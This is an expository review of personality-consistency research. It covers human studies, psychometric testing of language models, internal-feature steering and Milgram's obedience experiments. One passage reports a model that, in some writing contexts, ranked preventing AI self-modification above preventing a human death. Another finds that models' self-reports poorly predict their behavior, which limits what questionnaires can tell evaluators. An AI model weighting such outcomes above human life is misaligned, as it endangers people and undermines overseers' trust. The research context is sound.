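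### Fleeson's distributions of states

The camp researchers removed the average effect of each situation to isolate individual profiles, whereas Fleeson kept all the variation and measured its size. In studies he published in 2001, participants carried handheld computers for a few weeks and rated their current behavior several times a day, on scales from 1 to 7 for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. Psychologists call this method experience sampling, and they call a rating of how someone is acting at one moment a state. Each person's ratings on a trait form a distribution, which shows how often that person acted at each level.

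These distributions were wide. The standard deviation of a typical person's behavior across occasions was larger than the standard deviation of people's averages, and as large as the variation in their moods. *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics* more cautiously describes the variation within and between people as almost the same. W. W. Norton's *Traits and Types* notes that a typical individual covered almost the entire seven-point scale within two weeks, and varied more in extraversion and conscientiousness than in agreeableness or intellect. Yet Fleeson found that people's averages in one week typically correlated at around .9 with their averages in another.

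The two findings fit together arithmetically. Suppose that people's averages for extraversion have a standard deviation of 0.6, and that each person varies around his or her own average with a standard deviation of 0.9. The share of the total variance that lies between people is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.9²) = 0.36 / 1.17 ≈ .31

which is also the expected correlation between two single reports by the same person. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages of 35 reports, or five a day for a week, would correlate at .94. Now take two people, one with an average of 4.7 and the other with an average of 3.5. If their behavior follows a normal curve, the less extraverted of the two will be acting the more extraverted about 17 percent of the time. A stranger who met them both at such a moment would get them the wrong way round.

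The balance between the two kinds of variation differs in other samples. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, between 48 and 58 percent of the variance in daily states lay between people. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports 31 to 55 percent for behaviors and 54 to 67 percent for experiences. Weekly averages of experiences in that study correlated at .93 or more for neuroticism, extraversion and openness. The high stability of averages is therefore better established than any claim about which kind of variation is larger.

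Most of these figures come from people's ratings of themselves, and someone who is usually quiet may call herself talkative on a day when others would not describe her that way. As with Epstein's diaries, the averages may also be stable partly because people's circumstances are stable.

### Strong and weak situations

Some situations leave people more room to differ than others. W. W. Norton's *People Are Inconsistent* compares a house of worship, where implicit rules of decorum tightly limit behavior, with a party, where the rules allow more leeway. In the 1970s Mischel described a situation as strong when everyone understands it in the same way, expects the same behavior to be appropriate, has sufficient reason to behave that way, and is able to. A red traffic light is a strong situation, since nearly all drivers stop, whether cautious or daring. At a yellow light, which is a weak situation,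 cautious drivers brake while daring ones speed up.

An S-shaped curve captures the difference. Let the probability that a driver stops be

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + t))

where s is the pressure to stop and t is the driver's caution. Give a cautious driver t = 1 and a daring one t = −1. At a yellow light with s = 0, they stop with probabilities of 73 and 27 percent. At a red light with s = 5, the figures are 99.8 and 98.2 percent. The drivers are exactly as different in temperament as before, but a gap of 46 percentage points has shrunk to less than two.

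*How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* describes a newer model, the Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation, which applies the distinction between strong and weak to persons as well as situations. On the curve above, a driver with t = 10 would be a strong person because he stops at every light, even one that puts no pressure on him to stop.

The evidence for the distinction is mixed. Rustin Meyer, Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio (2009) found that conscientiousness predicts job performance better in occupations with weak situations than in those with strong ones, but Ulrike Maaß and Matthias Ziegler (2017) found that the strength of situational cues did not alter the link between narcissism and self-promotion. William Cooper and Michael Withey complained in 2009 that psychologists treated the idea as established without testing it properly. Part of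 the trouble is that the reasoning can be circular. If a researcher calls a situation strong because everyone behaved alike in it, its strength can't explain why they did. Meyer and his colleagues proposed four features that can be rated separately from the behavior: how clear the cues are, whether they agree with one another, how far the situation constrains people, and how serious the consequences of their actions are.

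### Persons, situations and behavior

Funder's personality triad brings these strands together. He proposed in 2006 that persons, situations and behaviors are so closely related that knowing any two should in principle make it possible to work out the third:

B = f(P, S), P = g(B, S), S = h(P, B)

The first equation describes the usual task of prediction. The second describes how people judge someone's character, which requires knowing the situation as well as the behavior. The third is less familiar, but a wife may use it when her usually calm husband comes home shouting and she infers that something terrible happened at work. The triad is also the basis for a criticism of research, because psychologists have many ways of measuring persons and far fewer of measuring situations. Funder wrote in 2008 that researchers chose the situations they studied almost entirely ad hoc.

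In practice, two parts of the triad rarely determine the third. Suppose a passenger thinks a driver is equally likely to be the cautious or the daring one from the traffic example. If the driver stops at a yellow light, the passenger should now be 73 percent confident that he is cautious. If he stops at a red light, the passenger should be only 50.4 percent confident. Good conduct is thus almost no evidence about character when there is strong pressure to behave well, as with a pupil's honesty in a closely watched exam. An observer learns more from weak situations, and needs many of them to distinguish an if–then profile from a general trait. The triad can also describe language models, with the context in place of the situation.

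### Present agreement and remaining disputes

Fleeson and Erik Noftle declared the debate over in a 2008 article, *The End of the Person-Situation Debate*. They argued that there are several kinds of consistency, so whether behavior is consistent depends on what one compares. Most researchers now accept that a person's behavior varies widely from moment to moment, that averages over weeks are very stable, and that people differ in how they respond to situations. The two research traditions have also moved closer together. In *Whole Trait Theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2014) divide a trait into a descriptive part, the distribution of states, and an explanatory part, the mechanisms that make a person react differently to different situations. Baumert, Schmitt and colleagues argue in *Integrating Personality Structure, Personality Process, and Personality Development* that psychologists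 need to study these three subjects together. The paper's 19 authors include Fleeson and Brent Roberts, who led the review of traits and life outcomes.

Researchers still disagree about what a trait is. Some think it is a cause inside the person that pulls behavior toward a certain level, while others think it is only a summary of many specific reactions. Mischel and Shoda's simulation illustrates the second view, since differences in average level appeared in it without any general disposition. A stable average is compatible with both views.

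Researchers also disagree about the finding that some people are reliably more variable than others. Part of the difference could come from how people use rating scales, since some choose the extremes and others stay near the middle. Researchers who suspect this have had participants rate unrelated things, including characters from *The Simpsons*. They have taken a link between the spread of those ratings and the spread of self-ratings as support for their view. *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* describes another explanation of such results as plausible.

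It is also unclear how many people have lasting if–then profiles. The camp study established a group average over one summer. *Idiographic Traits*, which models each person's pattern of behavior separately, finds that each person has a unique personality structure that changes with the situations they encounter. These structures were consistent over time for some people but not for others. A description of how someone reacts to criticism may therefore stay accurate for years for one person but soon go out of date for another.

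## Measurements of consistency in language models

Researchers who measure consistency in language models must first decide what counts as an individual model, because a correlation across situations is calculated over many individuals. They do not agree on the answer, whereas psychologists who study consistency in people rarely have to ask the question.

### What counts as one individual

The counterpart of the person in a language model could be the set of trained parameters, which stays the same in every conversation. It could also be a character that the parameters produce, such as the helpful assistant most users meet or a pirate a user has asked the model to play. A single conversation could also be the counterpart, since it has its own history and usually leaves no memory behind.

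Studies differ in what they count as an individual, and this affects what they can show. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave personality questionnaires to 18 models. To get enough respondents for their statistics, they put one of 50 short self-descriptions before each question, such as one from someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. Combining the descriptions with different instructions gave them 1,250 response profiles for each model. For each model, the individuals in these statistics were therefore imaginary people, all produced by the same parameters. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, instead treated each of 56 models as one respondent, with no character added. They acknowledge that what counts as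 an individual model is an open question.

The software around a model can also affect how consistent its answers are. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o-mini a questionnaire both directly and through AutoGen, a program that runs models as agents. When the prompt placed the respondent in various locations, the model's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points on a scale that goes up to 60. Through AutoGen, it fell by nearly 20 in several locations. These very different results came from one individual if the individual is the model's parameters, but from two if it includes the surrounding program.

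Any of these candidates could in principle have a lasting goal, so a study that finds no consistent trait at one level does not rule out a goal at another.

### Three kinds of variation

A model's answers can vary between repeated runs of the same prompt, between differently worded prompts with the same meaning, and between contexts that differ in meaning, such as writing a news article and writing a school essay. Mischel asked only about the third kind of variation in people.

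Suppose that several models respond in several contexts, with many wordings and runs in each. One can write each score as a sum:

y = A + B + I + W + E

A is how far the model differs from other models on average, and B is the effect that the context has on all of them. I is the model's own way of responding to that context, which corresponds to the if–then profiles in the summer-camp study. W is the effect of the wording and E is the chance element in a single run. Averaging over many wordings and runs removes W and E, and B leaves the order of the models unchanged. If the other parts are unrelated, the correlation between the models' scores in two contexts is

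r = Var(A) / [Var(A) + Var(I)]

where Var is the variance. A model whose answers jump about from run to run may thus be quite consistent in Mischel's sense once a researcher averages them. A model that repeats itself perfectly may still rank high in one context and low in another.

Most studies of models measure W and E, and few compute r. A study can also add text irrelevant to the question, as *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) does with moral judgments.

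### Questionnaire answers

*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) mostly varied how questions were presented. More than two dozen models answered one questionnaire on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers shuffled the questions into 250 orders, wrote 100 paraphrases of each question, and collected more than two million answers. In most experiments, the models always chose the most likely next fragment of text, which minimizes randomness.

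Changing the order of the questions changed the models' answers. The standard deviation of answers to the same question exceeded 0.3 on a five-point scale, even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. That threshold is fairly low, since a model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones. Letting models see their earlier answers made large models even more consistent but small ones less so.

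Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering varied more from run to run, although many assigned a higher probability to their final answer. Tosato and colleagues explain that a model produces a different justification each time, and each justification leads to its own conclusion. They also rewrote questions that make little sense for a program, such as replacing an item about being depressed with one about focusing on negative aspects, but this did not make the answers more consistent.

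The paper concludes that current models may lack the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency. This goes well beyond its evidence, which concerns the order and wording of questionnaire items rather than what a model does in different situations. Most of the models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced them.

The PTCBench study came closer to Mischel's question by changing the situation. Its prompts described the respondent as being in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or as having just gone through one of six life events, such as a divorce or job loss. Under neutral conditions, scores hardly changed over five repetitions. In some places, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored up to 10 points higher on openness and extraversion, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained more than 7 points in a bar. But the models were not actually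 in these places, and the prompt explicitly told them to take the surroundings into account, so they may have been describing how a person would feel there. These models are also no longer current.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (September 2026) reports on nine deployed models that answered seven questionnaires repeatedly in two languages. Their profiles were stable enough across repetitions to help identify the model, but identification worked less well from one language to the other. Mischel and Peake's students were similarly stable on repetition and less consistent when circumstances changed, though those correlations were for behavior rather than questionnaire answers.

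### Traits and answering habits

A stable profile need not reflect a trait. Some people agree with almost any statement, and they will look anxious if every item on a questionnaire describes anxiety. Psychologists guard against this with reversed items. Agreeing with "I worry about things" raises a person's neuroticism score, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. An anxious person agrees with only the first, while a habitual yes-sayer agrees with both.

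Meyer and colleagues used this contrast to separate traits from answering habits, which they call response bias. Let m be the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's position on the trait, and b the respondent's bias toward high numbers. Apart from noise, the average raw answers to ordinary items (F) and to reversed items (R) are

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

If F is the average raw answer to the ordinary items, R is the average raw answer to the reversed items, and m is the midpoint of the scale, then (F − R)/2 is the trait score's distance from the midpoint and (F + R)/2 − m is the bias. On a five-point scale, a model that answers 4 to everything has a trait score at the midpoint and a bias of 1. A person who answers 5 to the ordinary items and 1 to the reversed ones has the highest possible trait score and no bias.

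The same equations show how to tell which of the two accounts for differences between respondents. Where people differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, so the correlation between F and R is negative. Where they differ mainly in bias, it is positive. If trait and bias are unrelated and noise is negligible, the correlation is

ρ = (Var(b) − Var(θ)) / (Var(b) + Var(θ))

and the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2.

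The researchers compared their 56 models with 20,993 people who took the same 300-item questionnaire. For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 in people and +.68 in models, so the share from bias was 9 percent in people and 84 percent in models. Across all five traits, the share ranged from 9 to 16 percent in people and from 81 to 90 percent in models. Five models gave the same number for every item, but excluding them did not change the sign of any correlation.

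Choice tasks had the same problem as questionnaires. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that simply favors B will appear to seek risk. Across 29 scales and tasks, the apparent reliability of the models' answers depended almost entirely on how many items were reversed (r = −.95). On scales with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability, was between .85 and .96, which psychologists would normally read as a sign of a coherent trait. It dropped to around zero or below when half the items were reversed. A researcher could therefore make a model appear to have almost any profile by choosing which items to include.

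More capable models were less biased. On the scales with enough ordinary and reversed items, average bias was 0.48 in models with public parameters and 0.23 in proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. Profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still changed substantially when the researchers switched from ordinary to reversed items. Each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size, at least within one type of test, so the lasting difference between models was in how they used the answer scale.

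Comparing models with one another, like comparing people, reveals little about what they all have in common. In this study, though, most of the models' trait scores were near the midpoint, so the questionnaire did not reveal a strong shared trait either. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. Many of the items, such as one about enjoying parties, make sense only for someone with a body or a social life.

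Serapio-García and colleagues' *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, at first seems to show the opposite. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* presents it as the first scientifically validated personality test for chatbots. With some prompts, the models' answers were reliable and agreed with other questionnaires in the way that people's answers do. The evidence was stronger for larger models and those trained to follow instructions.

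But these two studies used the same 300 items to compare different individuals. The imaginary people differed because the researchers had given them different descriptions. Serapio-García and colleagues established that a capable model can maintain a described character through a long questionnaire. They also shaped characters with trait adjectives at nine levels of intensity, and the differences appeared in social media posts that the models wrote. This shows some consistency across tasks, but in the character described in the prompt. A model that can play many characters consistently need not have a strong character of its own. The models, from families such as PaLM and Llama 2, are several generations old.

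Better evidence that models differ from one another comes from outside personality testing. *Machine individuality* (2026) analyzes how models rate words on 14 scales, including morality and how pleasant a word is. It separates what all models agree on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, and each model's own responses to particular words. These word-specific responses accounted for 4.8 to 34.0 percent of the variation, depending on the scale. The summer-camp researchers isolated children's profiles in much the same way. However, a word gives a model much less to respond to than a situation does, and an unusual rating may not affect what the model does.

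Some researchers now use the vocabulary of personality without implying that models have psychological traits in the human sense. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), for example, defines a model's personality as a pattern of questionnaire answers and states that its profiles are not evidence of such traits.

### Self-reports and behavior

Mischel complained that personality questionnaires predicted little except answers to other questionnaires. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) tested whether this is also true of language models. The researchers gave 12 models personality questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over when some carried a penalty. In another, a user disagreed with the model's answer to a moral dilemma, and the researchers recorded whether the model changed its answer.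 Other tasks measured social bias and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent matched the direction found in humans, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but barely changed its tendency to give in.

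One weakness of this test is that Han and colleagues looked for links between self-reports and behavior within each model, while varying only the default instructions and the randomness of the output. Self-reports differ little under such small changes, especially since training to follow instructions had already made them steadier, and scores that vary so little cannot predict much. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also out of date. Even in people, the Big Five predict specific acts only weakly.

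*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., June 2026), by several of the same researchers, addressed this last objection. It tested 11 models with questions about broad traits and about specific intentions, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards in a particular game. For each model, the researchers used about 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire versions and calculated the correlation between its stated intentions and its behavior. When the model stated its intentions and acted in the same conversation, the average correlation for risk-taking, honesty and giving in to the user was .40, which is in the range found for people. The correlations for the Big Five were near zero.

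The researchers then put the questions in one conversation and the task in another.

| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior with and without the questions in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Giving in to the user | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit social bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

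The link disappeared for giving in to the user because the behavior itself changed once the questions were gone, as the last column shows. The questions described a policy, and models that had just been asked about it tended to adopt it. A stated intention in the context works rather like an instruction, and an agent that saves its plans in a file could carry that intention from one task to the next.

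Implicit bias, measured by asking models to pair names from social groups with other words, was almost perfectly repeatable. But models that reported stronger intentions to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. Training can thus firmly fix a behavior that contradicts the model's account of itself.

Across all tasks combined, self-reports and behavior were no longer connected in 9 of the 11 models when the conversations were separate; the exceptions were Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. Giving each model a detailed character made its self-reports more consistent but did not restore the connection in any of the nine. Asking a model beforehand what it will do therefore tells an evaluator little, unless the answer remains in the model's context.

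### Preferences in different contexts

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the kind of task. Earlier studies had asked models to choose between pairs of options and found that their preferences held when the wording changed. This study kept the pairs but placed them in four settings: a news article, a school essay, a post on the discussion site Reddit and a script for a video blog. A fifth version contained only the question. The model reasoned briefly about the task and then chose A or B.

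In the first experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six points, such as which has better vibes or a higher life expectancy. Each model answered 126,000 prompts. For each point and each pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether the choices differed by more than chance, and they did in 37 percent of the tests. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context also gave 37 percent, while paraphrasing the question gave 10 percent and changing the randomness of the output gave 5 percent, which is about what chance would produce. These percentages do not measure how large the differences were. The gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries moved by 1.9 places out of 15 on subjective points, but by only 0.4 on factual ones.

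The second experiment asked for choices between 50 outcomes, including saving a life, receiving money and preventing an AI from being shut down. From the choices, the researchers estimated a utility μ for each outcome, using a model in which the probability of preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is how much the judgment of each outcome fluctuates. If two utilities are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time.

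*LLMs Contain Multitudes* reports that the rankings of 50 outcomes correlated at .96 on average between contexts. Yet 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The correlation can still be high because the outcomes range from curing Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war, and any sensible respondent will keep such extremes apart even if the order of closely matched outcomes changes. The ratio of two outcomes' utilities, which earlier researchers had interpreted as an exchange rate, was typically 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. These ratios become erratic when the lower utility is close to zero, so the typical value is more informative than the extreme ones.

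Some of the changes concerned the AI itself. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three contexts. An evaluator who tested only the bare question would have missed this.

The experiment cannot show whether the model's preferences changed or only its idea of what suits a school essay. The argument from instability holds only if the preferences changed, because otherwise the model might have one steady aim, to produce what the reader expects.

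The .96 is a correlation between outcomes within one model, so it does not show whether the models keep their order. A smaller experiment in the paper comes closer. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics in the five contexts, and the researchers scored the texts for emotions and for the Big Five. They measured how well the ranking of models held up with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree. The average was .66. For k rankings, the average correlation between pairs is

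r = (kW − 1) / (k − 1)

With k = 5, this gives about .58. Mischel and Peake got .13 when they compared different kinds of conscientious behavior, even after averaging. The models therefore kept their rank order better than the students did, although the comparison is loose. The nine models differed very little, and tone in writing is probably easier to keep constant than conduct.

Context had the strongest effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models in the main experiments, and the weakest on the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. Tosato and colleagues had found that larger models were less affected by the order of questions. If both results are correct, capability reduces accidental variation and makes models respond more to differences in meaning, much as Mischel expected of people who make fine distinctions among situations. Five models are too few to establish this. Anthropic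 has since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.4, so these measurements do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### Features inside a model

Observing behavior can't settle whether something stable underlies it. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can also examine and change its internal activity. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B in *From Representations to Behaviors*. They organized the study around Funder's triad, treating the model's internal activity as the person, and adjusted that activity to see whether the model's choices changed.

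The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

1. For each Big Five trait, they collected 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one typical of a person high in the trait and one typical of a person low in it.
2. They looked for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other.
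3. They turned each of these features up and down while the model answered open questions, and selected one feature per trait that moved the answers in the right direction.
4. They paraphrased the reactions to check that the chosen feature was not merely responding to particular words.
5. They adjusted the feature again while the model gave advice in a separate set of everyday situations.

To turn a feature up or down, they changed the model's internal activity h to

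h′ = h + αφd

where d is the direction that corresponds to the feature, φ is the highest activity previously recorded for it, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. In the final test α was 1 or −1. The table shows how often the model chose the advice typical of a high level of the trait.

| Trait | Feature turned down | No change | Feature turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .63 | .71 | .78 |
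| Conscientiousness | .83 | .87 | .90 |
| Extraversion | .40 | .45 | .66 |
| Neuroticism | .10 | .21 | .44 |
| Openness | .52 | .52 | .54 |

The neuroticism feature had a large effect, while the openness feature did almost nothing. At least 94 percent of the answers remained usable, so damage to the model does not explain the changes. A cruder method, which added the average difference between the two kinds of reaction, left only 14 percent of answers usable when the researchers tried to raise neuroticism. In a test of social skills, the features had mixed effects, similar to those found in people. For example, the extraversion feature improved self-expression but made the model worse at managing details.

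These results support one part of the reply to the argument from instability. The model gave different advice in different situations, but changing a single internal quantity shifted its advice across the whole set. Variable behavior can therefore coexist with an internal structure that influences behavior in many contexts, as in Mischel and Shoda's network.

Zhang and colleagues changed the model's behavior by artificially raising or lowering the feature, but this does not show that the feature is a lasting trait. They did not show that it stays at a characteristic level without intervention, and its natural level may depend heavily on context. The scores are also averages, so a feature might have strong effects in some situations and none in others. A tendency to give anxious advice does not establish that the model has a goal, just as a stable profile does not establish that a child has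 one.

*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) examined how a model's internal activity varies with the situation. It identified neurons related to personality and recorded their activity on 1,200 questions for each of four topics. Questions on the same topic produced similar patterns, as one would expect if the model sorts situations into kinds. However, the statistical method searches for the directions that best separate the labeled topics, so some separation would appear in any case.

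An experiment on a single 8-billion-parameter model cannot show whether larger models have similar features. It also cannot show whether two models differ in their usual levels of these features, as psychologists' definition of a trait requires. Outside researchers can run such experiments only on models whose parameters are public, which rules out the leading proprietary models, as Kocielnik and colleagues point out.

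## Obedience experiments with people and with language models

An obedience experiment puts everyone in the same situation and counts how many obey, rather than ranking individuals. Stanley Milgram ran the best-known ones at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. With the Nazi genocide in mind, he wanted to find out whether ordinary people would hurt a stranger because someone in charge told them to.

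### Milgram's procedure

For the version he published in 1963, Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from a range of backgrounds, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). Robbins describes the sessions more fully in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. An experimenter in a gray coat told them the study was about punishment and learning. They drew slips of paper to decide who would be the "teacher" and who the "learner", but both slips said "teacher", so the real volunteer always got that part. He then watched the experimenter strap the accountant into a chair in the next room and attach an electrode to his wrist.

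The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels began at "Slight Shock" and reached "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches had only "XXX". He received a real shock of 45 volts as a sample. The memory test had five steps:

1. Read out a word and four possible partners for it.
2. Tell the learner whether his answer was right or wrong.
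3. If it was wrong, announce the voltage.
4. Press the switch.
5. Read out the correct pair.

After each wrong answer, the teacher moved up one switch. The learner received no shocks and made his mistakes on purpose. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the teacher had to count silence as a wrong answer. Whenever the teacher balked, the experimenter went through four "prods", from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended.

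None of the 40 men stopped before 300 volts. Twenty-six went all the way to 450, and the other 14 stopped earlier. The experimenter had no power to punish anyone, and the men could keep their $4.50 payment whatever they did. Because the sample was small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of full obedience is wide, from about 50 to 78 percent.

### The variations

Milgram repeated the experiment with variations and collected the results in his 1974 book. In most of the later versions the teacher could hear the learner, who demanded to be let out at 150 volts, later screamed, and fell silent after 330.

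| Variation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, the teacher can hear his protests | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher has to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
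| Another teacher presses the switches, participant does a different part of the task | 37 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

The differences between Milgram's conditions are mostly too large to be due to chance. People obeyed less when the victim was closer and the experimenter farther away, and hardly at all once others had refused. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders, nobody continued to the end. In *Obedience to Authority*, Uzelac and Yang report that a 2014 meta-analysis by Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry found an average obedience rate of about 43 percent across the conditions, well below the famous 65 percent. *Milgram’s lesser known experiments on conditions for dissent* (2025) notes that introductory courses often leave out the versions that reduced obedience.

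The table shows how much average obedience changed with the situation. It cannot show whether the people most likely to obey in one version would also have been the most likely to obey in another, because each person took part in only one. For example, we don't know whether the 16 who obeyed with the learner in the room would also have obeyed if the experimenter had given orders by telephone. Milgram's experiments therefore did not measure cross-situational consistency, although they are famous as evidence for situationism.

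### Replications and personality

Ethics rules no longer allow Milgram's full procedure, so Jerry Burger (2009) stopped everyone at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. He also screened out people who might be harmed by the stress, and told participants several times that they could leave and keep their money. Uzelac and Yang report that 70 percent were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's comparable version, a difference that could be due to chance.

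Burger could not observe how many participants would have continued to 450 volts, but Milgram's results allow an estimate. In Milgram's version, 33 of 40 participants passed 150 volts and 26 reached 450, or 79 percent of those who passed 150. If the same percentage of those who passed 150 volts in Burger's study had continued to 450, about 55 percent of all his participants would have reached it. This estimate assumes that people in 2006, when Burger ran the sessions, would have behaved like Milgram's participants between 150 and 450 volts.

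In another condition Burger had one other teacher refuse in front of the participant, and this made no difference. Milgram had used two, who quit one after the other, so perhaps one example is not enough. A Polish study in 2015 by Dariusz Doliński and colleagues followed Burger's method, and 90 percent of participants complied fully. Participants were three times as likely to withdraw when the learner was a woman, but with so few withdrawals this could be chance.

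Personality made some difference too. Alan Elms and Milgram (1966) invited back 20 men who had obeyed the experimenter and 20 who had defied him, and found that the obedient men scored higher on a scale of authoritarian attitudes. Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015) called people eight months after they had taken part in a French version of the experiment disguised as a television game show. Those who had given stronger shocks tended to be more agreeable and conscientious. Both studies measured personality after the experiment, so what people had done may have influenced their answers. Burger found little or no effect of empathy or the desire for control.

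Even without any questionnaire, the baseline shows that persons matter. Fourteen men stopped in exactly the situation in which 26 did not.

### Disbelief and departures from the script

Milgram's participants may have given the shocks because they saw through the deception and knew that nobody was being hurt. Gina Perry and colleagues argued this in 2019, reading Milgram's unpublished records as showing that people who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris disagree. In *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, published in Scientific American, they report that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. The similar levels are stronger evidence because Milgram asked about belief after revealing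 that the shocks were fake, when participants who had gone to 450 volts had good reason to say they had known all along. The participants' trembling and nervous laughter also fit badly with disbelief.

Virtual reality experiments complicate the objection further. Mel Slater and colleagues (2006) had people give shocks to a computer-generated learner who obviously could not feel them. Uzelac and Yang report that participants were more affected and complied less when they could see and hear her than when she communicated only by text. So people can respond to some degree to a victim they know is not real.

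Perry had earlier found from the recordings that the experimenter did not keep to his four prods and sometimes argued with people who wanted to stop. If people continued only under that much pressure, Milgram's description of a few standard phrases would be misleading. Kaposi (2021) checked everything the experimenter did on tapes of 140 sessions, and reports in *Please continue* that the first, polite prod was by far the most common and almost always worked, while arguments from the experimenter usually led people to leave at once. Improvised pressure therefore does not explain why so many continued.

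After giving 405 volts to a learner who had gone silent, one woman on the tapes asked the experimenter whether he thought the man was all right. He said "Please continue," and she went on to 420. Kaposi considers this a form of violence against the participant, because the experimenter dismissed her concern without answering it. The tapes do show that she was worried. Dolan (2016), in *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light*, describes a study of 117 recordings in which people who obeyed to the end had also tried to resist.

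### Why people went on

Milgram proposed that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible. The recordings fit this explanation poorly, because many participants tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answer as they read it out, which they would have had no reason to do if they were indifferent.

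Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that people continued because they identified with the scientific project and wanted it to succeed, which they call "engaged followership" rather than obedience. Several findings support this view. The 2014 meta-analysis found that obedience varied most with how legitimate the research seemed. In a 2014 experiment by Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney, appeals to science kept people at an unpleasant task, while prods that sounded like orders did not. Haslam and Reicher also observe, as Robbins reports, that only the fourth prod is a direct order and that no participant continued after hearing it.

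Kaposi and Sumeghy (2026) tested the account by checking whether obedient participants had carried out the memory experiment properly. They used 136 recordings from the four conditions closest to the baseline and coded all five steps of each shock sequence. Petrova (2026) reports the main results in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*. None of the participants who went to 450 volts followed the procedure throughout. On average, they broke it in 48.4 percent of their shock sequences, while those who eventually quit broke it in 30.6 percent of theirs before quitting.

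Some of that gap could arise because violations became more common as the shocks got stronger, and only the obedient group completed the late part of the session. But one violation is harder to explain this way. Obedient participants often read out the next question while the learner was still screaming, so he could not hear it and was bound to fail. Robbins reports that this happened in 28.7 percent of protest sequences for obedient participants and 9.4 percent for the others, and that the obedient group's rate was higher at every protest. Seven of the participants who quit had followed the procedure perfectly until then.

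If people had continued because they cared about memory research, they would probably have taken more care with the memory test. Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the sessions stopped being science, and that the experimenter allowed this by saying nothing about the broken rules. Followership may still be part of the explanation, since a person can identify with a project and carry it out badly under stress. The tapes can't show whether someone talked over the screams out of panic, out of haste or to avoid hearing them.

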